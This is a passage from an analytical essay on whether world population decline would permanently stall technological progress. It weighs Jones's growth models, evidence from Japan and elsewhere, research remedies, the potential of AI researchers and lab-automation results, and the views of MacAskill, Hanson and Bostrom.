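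Experiments haven't settled the matter either. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had groups of different sizes build paper planes over several "generations", and the smaller groups' planes improved most. But paper planes are easy to make, and Henrich's theory is mainly about skills that are hard to copy.

Even if Henrich is right about Tasmania, the modern world's population would take a long time to become comparably small. If it shrank by 1% a year, it would take nearly 1,400 years to fall from ten billion to ten thousand. People would also have written records, which Jones thinks may preserve knowledge. Records help less with skills that people learn mostly by practice, and nobody has good estimates of how quickly a large, literate society would lose those.

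### What Japan can and cannot show

Japan might seem to offer a test, since its population of working age has been shrinking for decades. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, compare it with the United States:

| 1990–2019 | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of working-age adults | −14% | +30% |
| Growth of total output, per year | 0.93% | 2.49% |
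| Growth of output per working-age adult, per year | 1.44% | 1.56% |

Japan's economy grew much more slowly than that of the United States, but nearly all of the gap came from having fewer adults of working age. Output per working-age adult rose slightly faster in Japan between 1998 and 2019.

Sicari (2026) reports in *Reviving business dynamism in Japan* that Japan's output per hour worked grew by 1.2% a year between 2000 and 2008 but by only 0.3% between 2019 and 2024. Sicari also reports that Japan is weak by international standards at starting new firms and closing unproductive ones. According to a Collège de France lecture page, ageing may have discouraged innovation, but the failure of new firms to displace old ones mattered more.

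It's hard to say how much of this slowdown comes from population decline. The economist Takeo Hoshi argued in 2026 that it explains only a small part. Mori, in *Demography in disguise*, objects that this kind of growth accounting treats population and productivity as independent. If fewer people means less innovation or fewer start-ups, the method will count some of the harm from population decline as a separate productivity problem.

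Japan's record would not test Jones's theory even if we could explain it perfectly, because Japan also uses ideas from other countries. Jones argues that a country's living standards depend in the long run on the total population of all the countries that create ideas. If a country with 5% of the world's researchers loses half of them, world research effort falls by only 2.5%, and the country can still use everyone else's discoveries. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues rely on the same idea in one version of their model, which uses American growth as a rough measure of how fast the world's technological frontier is advancing.

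Japan has shown that a country can keep getting richer as its population shrinks while the rest of the world goes on inventing, but if the world's population shrank, there would be nowhere else to import ideas from.

### Have falling birth rates helped growth?

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Jones more directly. It compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their growth between 1970 and 2020. For every one fewer birth a year per 100 people, a country's output per working-age adult ended about 27% higher. Countries with lower birth rates had fewer workers but about the same total output, and their TFP grew faster.

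Countries with lower birth rates exported more high-tech goods, and a larger share of their patents were for information technology. One explanation is that a shortage of young workers pushed firms to develop and adopt labour-saving machines. Scarce labour may therefore change what people invent, but because the patent measures are shares, they don't show that a smaller population invents more in total.

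A fall in the birth rate makes a population both smaller and older, so the study uses deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects. Most military deaths were of young men, which left the population older, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age mix much. In 31 countries four decades after the war, each 1% of the population lost to military deaths was associated with roughly 9% higher income per person, and each 1% lost to civilian deaths with roughly 4% lower income. The estimate for civilian deaths is imprecise, though it is clearer in a smaller sample of 18 countries with better data on age.

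Taken at face value, the war results suggest that having fewer people does harm, but that a shortage of young workers does enough good to outweigh the harm. This is compatible with Jones's theory. However, the countries that lost the most civilians also suffered invasion and destruction, which could have held them back in other ways.

The economics blogger Noah Smith objects that the main result is no longer statistically significant across countries with controls for education, urbanisation and region. The study finds a similar pattern among American local labour markets, but he argues that these share ideas, machines and people. A company that patents a robot in Boston can easily use it in Gary, Indiana, and talented people may have moved to cities such as Boston for reasons unrelated to birth rates.

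The exchange of ideas between countries is an even bigger problem for using this study against Jones. If a smaller world population produced fewer ideas, every country would have fewer to use. A comparison between countries would miss that loss, because it detects only why some grow faster than others.

The past may also be a poor guide to much lower birth rates. Smith quotes Fernández-Villaverde's calculation that about 40% of a population would remain after a century at 1.56 births per woman, but only about 3.5% at 0.75. No country in the study had experienced anything like the second case. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the declines ahead, particularly in China, will be faster than any in their data and could have different effects.

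### Older populations and invention

A shrinking population is also an older one, which could reduce invention further if older people have fewer new ideas or start fewer businesses. The evidence is mixed. Smith cites Maestas, Mullen and Powell, who found that productivity grew more slowly in American states that aged faster between 1980 and 2010, and Aksoy and colleagues, who linked low fertility to slower growth in rich countries. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that the first result depends on which other factors the analysis includes and on whether it covers Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. They add that such studies usually cover shorter periods than their own.

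Some of the disagreement may arise because people are discussing different things. An older population could start fewer firms and make fewer original discoveries while its existing firms bought more machines to replace young workers. Productivity might then rise for decades even though people were producing fewer new ideas.

In the very long run, ageing matters less than population decline because it reduces the number of active researchers once rather than every year. An Economics Observatory article explains that if fertility stays at a constant low level, the working-age share of the population eventually settles at a permanently lower level. If ageing cut research effort by a fifth at the outset and the population then shrank by 1% a year, total future research effort would equal 80 years at today's level instead of 100. If β is 3, that would lower the ceiling from about 1.6 times today's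 technology to 1.5.

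## Ways to add research effort, with and without AI

Even in a shrinking population, people could do more research per head. Splitting the number of researchers in Jones's equation into its parts makes it easier to see what each remedy would change:

growth rate of technology = α × (population × research share × ability)^λ × A^(−β)

The research share is the proportion of everyone's years spent on research, so it rises if more people become researchers or researchers retire later. Ability is how much the average researcher can discover compared with today. Better instruments, laboratories and funding rules raise α.

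Most remedies raise one of these terms only once. Doubling the world's research share would double the research done each year, but that amount would still shrink along with the population. A lasting remedy would have to keep raising research per head as fast as the population fell.

### How far a one-off gain goes

A permanent tenfold rise in effort per head would give a population that shrinks by 1% a year the equivalent of 1,000 more years of research at today's rate, instead of 100. With β at 3, λ at 1 and growth of 1% a year before the change, an m-fold rise puts the ceiling on technology at

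A* = (1 + 3m)^(1/3)

A tenfold increase raises the ceiling from about 1.6 times today's technology to 3.1 times, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 6.7 times. The table compares these results with those for a lower β.

| Ceiling on technology (today = 1) | No change | 10 times the researchers | 100 times the researchers | Increase needed to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, λ = 1 | 2.0 | 11 | 101 | 9-fold |
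| β = 2, λ = 3/4 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 9.2 | 124-fold |
| β = 3, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 333-fold |

In the middle row, better methods raise the ceiling more than extra people do, because extra people duplicate some of each other's work. Having ten times as many researchers raises the ceiling to 4.0, while making the same researchers ten times as productive raises it to 5.3.

The timing of the gain also matters. If the tenfold rise came a century late, the population would already have fallen by almost two-thirds, and the ceiling would be 2.4 instead of 3.1 (with β at 3). A society that raised its research share by 1% a year, just enough to keep the number of researchers constant, could keep doing so for more than 650 years before everyone was a researcher. But it would end up with only 2.9 times today's technology, because the population would be very small by the time most people were doing research.

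### Remedies that need only people

By UNESCO's count, the world had roughly 1,300 researchers per million people around 2020. The United States had between 4,000 and 5,000, South Korea more than 8,000, and sub-Saharan Africa only about 100. If the whole world matched South Korea, there would be at least six times as many researchers, and the ceiling would rise to about 2.7. Raising the ceiling to ten times today's technology would require 333 times as many researchers, or more than 40% of all people, including children and pensioners.

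Even keeping the same fraction of the world's people in research will take some effort. Africa has relatively few researchers per person and its share of the world population is growing, so the fraction will fall unless African countries train and employ many more researchers.

Some of the extra researchers could be very good. In a 2019 study, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that American children whose parents were in the top 1% of earners were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. They estimated that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and people from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. Poverty also wastes talent that people have already shown. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule found that International Mathematical Olympiad competitors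 from poor countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than competitors from rich countries with the same score.

These gains overlap with the gain from a larger research share, because many of the missing inventors would be among the new researchers. If average ability halved as research grew, as Ekerdt and Wu estimate it did in the United States, six times as many researchers would count as only three times as many, and the ceiling would be about 2.2. Recruiting people whom poverty or discrimination now keeps out could prevent some of that fall in ability.

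Longer careers add less. Someone who starts research at 30 and retires at 75 instead of 65 does 29% more research if they stay equally productive. Much longer lives would add much more, because people would have to learn the basics of a field only once. But if births keep falling by 1% a year, the number of people yet to be born is finite, so any finite lifespan still gives a finite amount of research. If people lived for a thousand years, their careers might be 25 times as long as today's, which would raise the ceiling to about 4.2.

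Some good evidence on funding comes from Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The institute supports people for years at a time and tolerates early failure. Its researchers published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. But the institute chooses an elite, so the same rules might do less for the average scientist, and highly cited papers don't necessarily advance technology. It therefore seems optimistic to guess that better funding could double the productivity of all research.

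| Remedy | What it changes | Assumed gain | Ceiling (β = 3, λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.6 |
| Ten more working years | research share | 1.3-fold | 1.7 |
| Better funding everywhere | α | 2-fold | 1.9 |
| Talent lost to poverty or exclusion | research share and ability | 4-fold | 2.4 |
| World research share at South Korea's level | research share | 6-fold | 2.7 |
| Longer careers, better funding and South Korea's share together | all of these | 16-fold | 3.6 |

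A world with 3.6 times today's technology would be much better off than one with 1.6 times, but these improvements don't remove the ceiling. If the population stayed constant, there would be no ceiling, and the same 16-fold gain would matter much more. It would cut the time needed to reach ten times today's technology from about 33,000 years to about 2,100.

### Better instruments and ordinary computers

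The estimates of β already include the past benefits of better instruments. Better technology will keep producing better instruments, but that alone is no reason to expect the lasting gain that the other remedies don't provide.

Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. The working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

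Economists call tasks like these *weak links*. If a researcher spends half the week on calculations and half on experiments, and a computer takes over the calculations, the researcher can do twice as many experiments, but a faster computer would not increase that number further.

### Researchers who don't have to be born

AI researchers could add research effort in two ways. They could take over the tasks that ordinary computers can't do, and their number would depend on how many computers people build rather than on the birth rate. A firm can copy a trained model in minutes, while raising and training a human scientist takes about thirty years.

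Suppose AI systems could do every research task, and people kept enough computers running to do 1,000 times as much research as today. With β at 3, technology would reach ten times its present level in about 33 years instead of 33,000. With β at 2 and λ at 3/4, it would take about 28 years. If the number of AI researchers stayed constant, technological growth would still slow eventually, but there would be no limit on the level technology could reach. If their number grew by 30% a year, technology would grow by 10% a year in the long run when β is 3.

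But copies of the same model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ. If λ were 1/2, a thousandfold increase in researchers would raise output only 32-fold.

### When some tasks still need people

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied what happens when machines can do only some research tasks. They argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what people are good at.

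The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some tasks still produce only a finite amount of research. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

If machines do a share s of equally important research tasks in unlimited amounts, and everybody moves to the tasks that remain, research output rises by a factor of

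(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

If nobody can move, the exponent is σ/(1 − σ), and the gain is much smaller. The table uses 0.3 for research too, although nobody knows the right value.

| Share of research tasks that machines do | Gain if people stay in their old tasks | Gain if people move to the remaining tasks | Ceiling if they move (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold | 2.1 |
| 95% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold | 6.0 |
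| 99% | 7.2-fold | 720-fold | 13 |
| 100% | no fixed limit | no fixed limit | depends on the number of computers |

Most of the benefit comes from automating the last few tasks. Going from 95% to 99% of tasks automated raises research output tenfold, whereas automating the first half less than triples it.

Automation could also provide a lasting gain if it never stopped. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that when machines keep taking over tasks and λ is 1, technology eventually grows at the rate

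(growth from continued automation + growth in the number of researchers) / β

They ask whether automation can replace population growth, and answer "Maybe!" With σ at 0.3, automation would offset a population decline of 1% a year if the share of research tasks that need people fell by about 0.7% a year, or roughly half every century. The share would have to keep falling forever, although the rate doesn't sound very demanding. If 5% of tasks always need people, the gain from automation eventually stops growing and the ceiling returns.

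Jones and Tonetti go further by making automation depend on new ideas, so that it slows down when research does. In their model, new ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They describe the strength of this loop with a number, Φ. When total output rises by 1%, and research spending rises with it, the resulting ideas eventually raise income per person by Φ%. If Φ is above 1, growth feeds itself even when the population is constant. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

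Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

In a draft from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that Φ is about 0.95 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. The formula then gives growth of 19% a year in the very long run if the population grows by 1% a year, as they assume, and no growth if the population is constant. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, they estimated that Φ is about 2, and growth accelerates whether or not the population grows.

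So even if AI takes over more and more of the work, the loop must also be strong enough to run without population growth. Past automation appears to have fallen just short of that, at an estimated 0.95 when 1 is needed. That gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, which relies partly on ChatGPT's judgements about which tasks were automated in which year.

### How fast, and how certain

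Weak links also slow the acceleration. If AI follows the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti expect growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the faster case, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes in the model become infinite before 2060 unless people remain essential for some tasks. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

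In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to these bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Charles Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because they expect automation sooner than Jones does. When that response was written, the fastest scenario in the paper had growth of 13% in 2040, so the estimates had risen since March.

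The date hardly matters for the question of stagnation, because even the slow scenario has growth rising for at least the next fifty years, and a world population that peaked in the 2050s or 2080s would have shrunk only a little by then. Stagnation depends more on whether some essential task will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades include running a kindergarten and comforting an elderly patient with dementia at night. Those tasks could hold back national income without holding back science, because research doesn't depend on them. The weak links in research are more likely to be choosing problems, doing experiments and judging results.

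### What AI researchers could do by late 2026

The most impressive evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The credit matters because choosing a promising method is one of the tasks that might still need people. OpenAI has also announced results on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory.

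AI research is another field in which AI systems already do much of the work. The 46% success rate mentioned in the first section comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), that figure had doubled since March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate without human help rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

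The results also varied a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The theory of weak links describes this pattern, and OpenAI predicted in September that the tasks hardest to automate would become bottlenecks, along with computing power. High-level planning was still only a tiny fraction of its agents' work.

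By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its human researchers worked, but that doesn't mean research effort had quadrupled. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents. If that answer is right, 60 people with agents get about as much done as 100 without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the field suits AI unusually well, but this estimate is more useful than a count of agent hours.

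### From proofs to experiments

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains that in mathematics an AI system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and test them immediately at almost no cost. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

Lab experiments already seem to limit how much scientists gain from AI. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American researchers, who reported saving about seven hours a week, but nearly half of them had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Saving seven hours in a 45-hour week makes a researcher about 1.2 times as productive, or less if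 the extra ideas go untested.

Tests in real laboratories show a large gap between planning an experiment and carrying it out. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes AI Scientists' Last Exam, a project that connected seven AI models to two automated laboratories and let them run 4,079 experiments. In one kind of task, a model had to mix liquids to produce a target colour, usually within twelve attempts. With four ingredients, the models met the strict standard in 3 of 54 runs in Sydney and in 15 runs in Singapore. With eight, they never met it in 54 runs.

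The same models did much better in simulations. GPT-5.5 scored 91 for optimising recipes on a simulated machine but only 16 on a real one. When the organisers made the pipetting equipment slightly inaccurate without telling the models, the models got back on target in 12 of 20 runs. One model, Claude, detected that an old recipe now gave a different result, but kept using measurements from before the change alongside new ones until the last round.

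These results probably understate what AI can do with a bigger budget. DeepTech also reports that GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins in an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, and cut the cost per unit of protein by about 40%. A model that chooses experiments badly can still make progress if it can run thousands of them, which is possible when the experiments consist of mixing liquids but not when they are clinical trials.

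Choosing what to do next is harder. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what to do next. The best agent met 41% of the grading criteria. No agent met more than 9% of the criteria on designing experiments, and none met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment to do first. In one case, four of the five agents designed the experiment that would show whether a signal was killing the cells or merely accompanying their death, but put it second.

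Reilly and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of data, so they have an interest in finding a gap. They also treated the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, which it may not always have been. But they found that the agents usually had the knowledge they needed. They took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence telling GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best agents, what to pay attention to. It then got all five right.

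Models are also improving quickly at reading laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 67% on it, compared with 44% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but still made basic mistakes, such as counting empty spots on a dish as bacterial colonies.

Some of the delay in experimental science remains however clever the experimenter is, because cells take time to grow. Such delays could slow growth considerably over the next few decades, but they matter much less over centuries, since slow experiments don't cap growth as long as machines can keep running them.

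### If AI stayed at its 2026 level

If AI stayed at its 2026 level, research would still get a one-time gain, with its size depending mainly on how many research tasks existing models can do.

The evidence above suggests that AI had already made researchers about 1.2 times as productive in science generally and perhaps 1.7 times as productive in AI research. If those gains applied to all research and never grew, they would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to between 1.7 and 1.8. This estimate is low because people had only just started using agents heavily.

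Building more computers would help at first. Suppose frozen AI can do half of all research tasks, and σ is 0.3. If the AI systems together do as much work as the human researchers, research output doubles. If they do ten times as much, it rises 2.7-fold. Beyond that, even an unlimited number of copies adds almost nothing, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks. If frozen AI could do 95% of the tasks, the limit would be 72-fold, so building far more computers would be worthwhile.

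Historical evidence also suggests that freezing AI would greatly reduce productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023, or 57% under a more cautious assumption about σ. Most of the gain came from machines taking on new kinds of work, which frozen AI would be least able to do.

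Still, people could find ways to do more with AI models even if the models themselves were frozen. The *LabBench* result shows that better instructions can get much more out of an unchanged model, and people would have centuries to work out good instructions. Engineers could also build laboratories that are easier for the models to use, with more reliable robots and sensors that report when something has gone wrong. The models could then do some tasks that needed a person in 2026.

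However, more copies wouldn't necessarily produce more varied ideas. In *LabBench*, every agent failed the same 182 of the 406 grading criteria, and when one agent missed a criterion, the others usually did too, even though five different companies had built them. If existing models share a blind spot, running a million copies won't remove it. A shrinking number of human researchers would have to find the ideas that the models missed.

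The number of computers might also stop growing, because building chips and power stations takes workers and a shrinking population would have fewer of them. If frozen AI can't run these industries, the supply of computers would eventually shrink, and technology would still reach a limit, though a higher one than without AI. Technology could keep advancing without limit only if the 2026 models, with better robots and enough practice, could do every essential research task and keep their own hardware running.

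## Whether a human-only slowdown would be permanent

Suppose AI never takes over research, because it stays frozen or because people keep it out. The case that human science would then stall for good has four premises:

1. Each further proportional gain in technology takes more research than the last.
2. The amount of research people do each year stops growing, or shrinks.
3. Nothing ever reverses either trend.
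4. Technological potential lies beyond the level people have reached by then.

The argument's four premises don't imply its conclusion that people never reach their potential. A population that stops growing but doesn't shrink can satisfy all four and still pass any given level of technology if it has enough time. The argument also requires either a research force that shrinks to nothing or a deadline.

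The evidence that ideas get harder to find goes back further than the data Bloom and colleagues used. In the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill estimates that research effort has risen at least 500-fold since 1800, while growth in the most advanced economies has stayed roughly steady. Research productivity has therefore fallen at least 500-fold. The nineteenth-century part of this estimate is crude because it extrapolates from two pairs of case studies. If technology grew by about 1.5% a year over those two centuries, it rose about 20-fold, and β is slightly above 2, close to the lower of the two values Jones uses.

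### A population can't shrink for ever

Jones's ceiling on technology depends on a population that never stops shrinking. The equations allow fractions of a person, so the decline can continue forever, but a real population would die out. At 1% a year, today's population of about eight billion would fall to two people in roughly 2,200 years. Taken literally, the model describes extinction, not a civilisation that stagnates for a million years. Any population that lasts that long must have stopped shrinking at some point.

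Suppose it settles at one billion, an eighth of today's population, and the same share of people do research. If β is 3, λ is 1 and today's research force would start with growth of 1% a year, technology after t years is

A = (1 + 3 × 0.01 × t/8)^(1/3)

This comes to about 3.4 times today's level after 10,000 years and a little over 15 times after a million. The calculation leaves out research done while the population is falling, but if it fell by 1% a year from eight billion to one billion, that research would equal only 87 years of research at today's rate.

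So progress has no ceiling if the population levels off, as long as people keep doing research, but they may not. The United States spent 3.1% of its GDP on research and development in 2019. If the world spends 3% of its income on research that permanently raises income by 1%, it gets the money back in about three years. After 10,000 years at one billion people, a year's research would raise income by only about 0.003%, and getting the money back would take around 900 years. No company invests on that timescale, and few governments do. People would still make some discoveries out of curiosity or while solving problems at work, but the share of income spent on research would probably fall, and progress would be even slower than the equation implies.

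Forgetting is a more serious problem, because it can cap technology even if the population is constant. With today's research force and a β of 3, losing 0.1% of technology a year would cap it at 2.2 times today's level. With one billion people, the cap would be barely above today's level. For today's research force to reach ten times today's level, losses would have to stay below 1% every thousand years, or 1% every century if β is 2.

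Nobody knows whether people could keep their losses that low, though it is easier to rediscover something if you know that it once existed.

### How long it would take

If people forget nothing, the equation for a constant research force also shows how long it takes to reach a given level of technology:

years needed = (A^β − 1) / (β × g₀)

Here g₀ is today's growth rate, again 1% a year.

| Years needed at today's research effort | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
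|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's technology | 900 | 5,000 | 33,000 |
| 100 times | 9,900 | 500,000 | 33 million |
| 1,000 times | 99,900 | 50 million | 33 billion |

If λ is 1, a world of one billion people would need eight times as long in every case. If β is 3, that world would take about 270,000 years to reach ten times today's level of technology and about 270 million years to reach a hundred times that level.

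The most obvious deadline is the end of life on Earth. As the Sun brightens, carbon dioxide levels will fall until most trees and many food crops can't photosynthesise, and later the planet will become too hot for the human body. The estimates MacAskill reviews range from 100 million years, an early figure for the loss of those plants, to about 1.3 billion years for the unsurvivable heat. What We Owe The Future uses a cautious estimate of 500 million years. In that time, research effort at today's level would raise technology about 250-fold if β is 3, or about 3,000-fold if β is 2.

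That deadline isn't fixed, because better technology could let people cool the planet or leave it. Stars will keep forming for roughly a hundred trillion years. People would need only enough technology to live elsewhere, which may be far less than they could eventually develop.

Extinction could come much sooner. MacAskill puts the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, not counting a takeover by AI. If β is 3, people would need 33,000 years to reach ten times today's technology. Their chance of surviving that long would be about 4% if the risk stayed at 1% a century, and 72% if it stayed at 0.1%. If β is 2, they would need only 5,000 years, and their chance would be 61% at the higher risk and 95% at the lower.

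Humanity would be unlikely to survive 33 million years at any plausible level of extinction risk. For even odds of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about one in half a million per century. A species with an average lifespan of a million years, roughly what biologists estimate for mammals, faces a risk of about one in ten thousand per century. So if full potential lies at a hundred times today's technology and β is 3, a constant population would almost certainly die out before reaching it, even though its technology would have no ceiling.

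### What "ten times today's technology" means

These calculations treat technological potential as a multiple of today's TFP, and nobody knows what multiple to use. Bostrom's technological maturity includes control over nature, but TFP measures only productivity, and it weights each improvement by how much people spend on the product. TFP also rises when markets work better, even if nobody can do anything new. Engineers might approach the physical limits of computing, or doctors might learn to cure most diseases, long before TFP rises tenfold.

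Income may not have an upper limit. MacAskill argues that the number of atoms within reach puts an absolute limit on economic growth, but the philosopher Eric Schliesser, writing at Crooked Timber, asks why people couldn't keep getting more value out of each atom. If they could, a civilisation could never reach a potential defined by income, but it could still acquire every important capability. This is a good reason to define potential by capabilities, as Bostrom does, although nobody can measure how far we are from acquiring them.

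The premise that technology could advance well beyond today's still seems safe. No known law of physics rules out stopping ageing or settling other stars, and nobody can do either yet. It is less clear how much more research such things would take. If β is 3 and the most important capabilities require only twice today's TFP, a constant population could have them in about 230 years. If the population instead shrank by 1% a year, TFP would level off at 1.6 times today's level, just short of what they require.

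Schliesser objects mainly to the extrapolation itself. He argues that MacAskill doesn't distinguish carefully enough between Jones's scenario and a forecast, and that over very long periods even small mistakes in a model have large effects. The table supports this. Changing β from 3 to 2 makes no great difference over the next century, but it cuts the time needed for a hundredfold improvement from 33 million years to 500,000. The record since 1800 covers perhaps a 20-fold rise in technology, so projecting a further tenfold rise is a moderate extrapolation, but projecting a further hundredfold rise is a guess.

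Part of the criticism is about the wrong kind of model. Schliesser describes the model as a version of Solow–Swan, an older theory that doesn't explain where technological progress comes from. But in the endnotes, MacAskill bases the claim about stagnation on models like Romer's and Jones's, which are meant to explain that progress, though they can be wrong too.

Schliesser also points out that a future leap in productivity need not have the same causes as the scientific and industrial revolutions, which makes a confident prediction of permanent stagnation hard to defend. The point is much weaker evidence that a leap will happen, since unforeseen causes could also lower productivity.

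### Would anyone start again?

People who read MacAskill as saying that stagnation is inevitable may assume that he also thinks it would last for ever. He doesn't. In a note to What We Owe The Future, he gives his odds for the rest of this century:

| Trajectory to 2100 | MacAskill's probability in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Slower growth, tending towards stagnation | 35% |
| Faster growth, perhaps because of AI | 30% |
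| Growth at about the same rate as in the past century | 25% |
| A catastrophe that kills billions | 10% |

MacAskill warns that the numbers are extremely uncertain and that he would probably disagree with several of them by the time the book came out. They also include futures with AI researchers. Leaving out the faster-growth trajectory, as a rough way to exclude AI, makes the chance of stagnation 35 in 70, or 50%. He has since told the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours that he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. That possibility makes stagnation less likely overall, but it doesn't affect what would happen without AI.

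The book gives an example of how long stagnation might last. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10% chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The average is then nearly 1,200 years, although stagnation would most likely end after about 200. Most of that average comes from the unlikely case, so a small change in its probability would change the average a lot.

MacAskill expects a slowdown to end eventually because only one society has to restart progress. He argues that without human-level AI to hold a culture in place, cultures will keep changing over thousands of years, and eventually one will restart growth. History offers some support. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly between 1200 and 1400, though scholars disagree about when and how much. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 books, while European presses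 printed a billion. Science as a whole kept going because Europe was a separate society with different institutions.

The number of independent societies therefore matters a great deal. If ten societies each had an independent 1% chance per century of restarting research (an invented figure), the average wait until one did so would be about 1,000 years. If they all shared one culture and succeeded or failed together, it would be 10,000 years. MacAskill worries that the world is already moving towards a single culture, and that a world government could make it even more uniform.

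A society that wanted to restart rapid progress would also have little economic incentive to regrow its population. According to *What We Owe The Future*, reaching the necessary size would take so long that a country would be richer only after hundreds of years, so people would have to want more children for other reasons.

Technologies other than AI might help. One of the scientists who cloned macaque monkeys said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning people. A country could in principle raise many clones of its best scientists, but each would still need a childhood, an education and somebody willing to bring them up. Unless cloning also increased the number of births, it would therefore give only a one-off gain, by raising the average ability of researchers. Jones mentions a more powerful possibility, that new discoveries reduce mortality to zero. Even a very low birth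 rate would then make the population grow.

### Hanson's several-century pause

Robin Hanson expects population growth to return first and innovation much later. His default forecast in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* is an economic decline and a pause in innovation that begin in about 40 years and last several centuries. Population would then rise again because insular groups such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews have many children. He compares them with the early Christians, who had large families and came to dominate a declining Rome.

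Hanson argues that stagnation removes the penalty for rejecting new technology. Today a group that refuses new machines and medicines falls further behind its neighbours every decade. If nobody is inventing anything, the gap stops widening, and the group can keep growing while its neighbours shrink.

The same traits could delay a return to research. The blog post *I don’t think the Amish are the future of America* argues that such groups keep their birth rates high by keeping women at home and poorly educated. If that is right, these groups could restore the world's population but not its number of researchers. Excluding women would by itself only halve the number of potential researchers, but a general suspicion of outside learning, kept up for centuries, would harm research much more.

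Such groups may not keep their high birth rates, however. In Clearer Thinking's *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), a podcast interview, Dean Spears gives the example of French Catholics in Quebec. The grandmother of his co-author Michael Geruso was one of perhaps nine siblings, but Geruso has one brother and one child. Spears thinks it implausible that any group could keep its children in the group and its birth rate high through centuries of change.

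His scepticism counts as much against a permanent halt as against Hanson's recovery. If no culture can keep its birth rate high for thousands of years, it's hard to see why every culture would keep its birth rate low for that long, or why all of them would keep rejecting research. People who leave a high-fertility group could also become researchers. As long as the group keeps growing despite these losses, more people will leave it in each generation, and some of them will presumably want to be scientists.

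History is less encouraging about how long this might take. Frey points out in *How Progress Ends* that stagnation was normal for most of human history. If Jones is right, those long periods ended largely because populations were slowly growing, so a world with a shrinking population couldn't count on stagnation ending the same way.

### When a pause becomes permanent

A pause of several centuries would deprive the people living through it of whatever medicines and comforts research might have given them, but it would matter much less to a civilisation that might last for millions of years. Bostrom counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent, and he distinguishes three forms: a collapse without recovery, a plateau below technological maturity, and an endless cycle of collapse and recovery.

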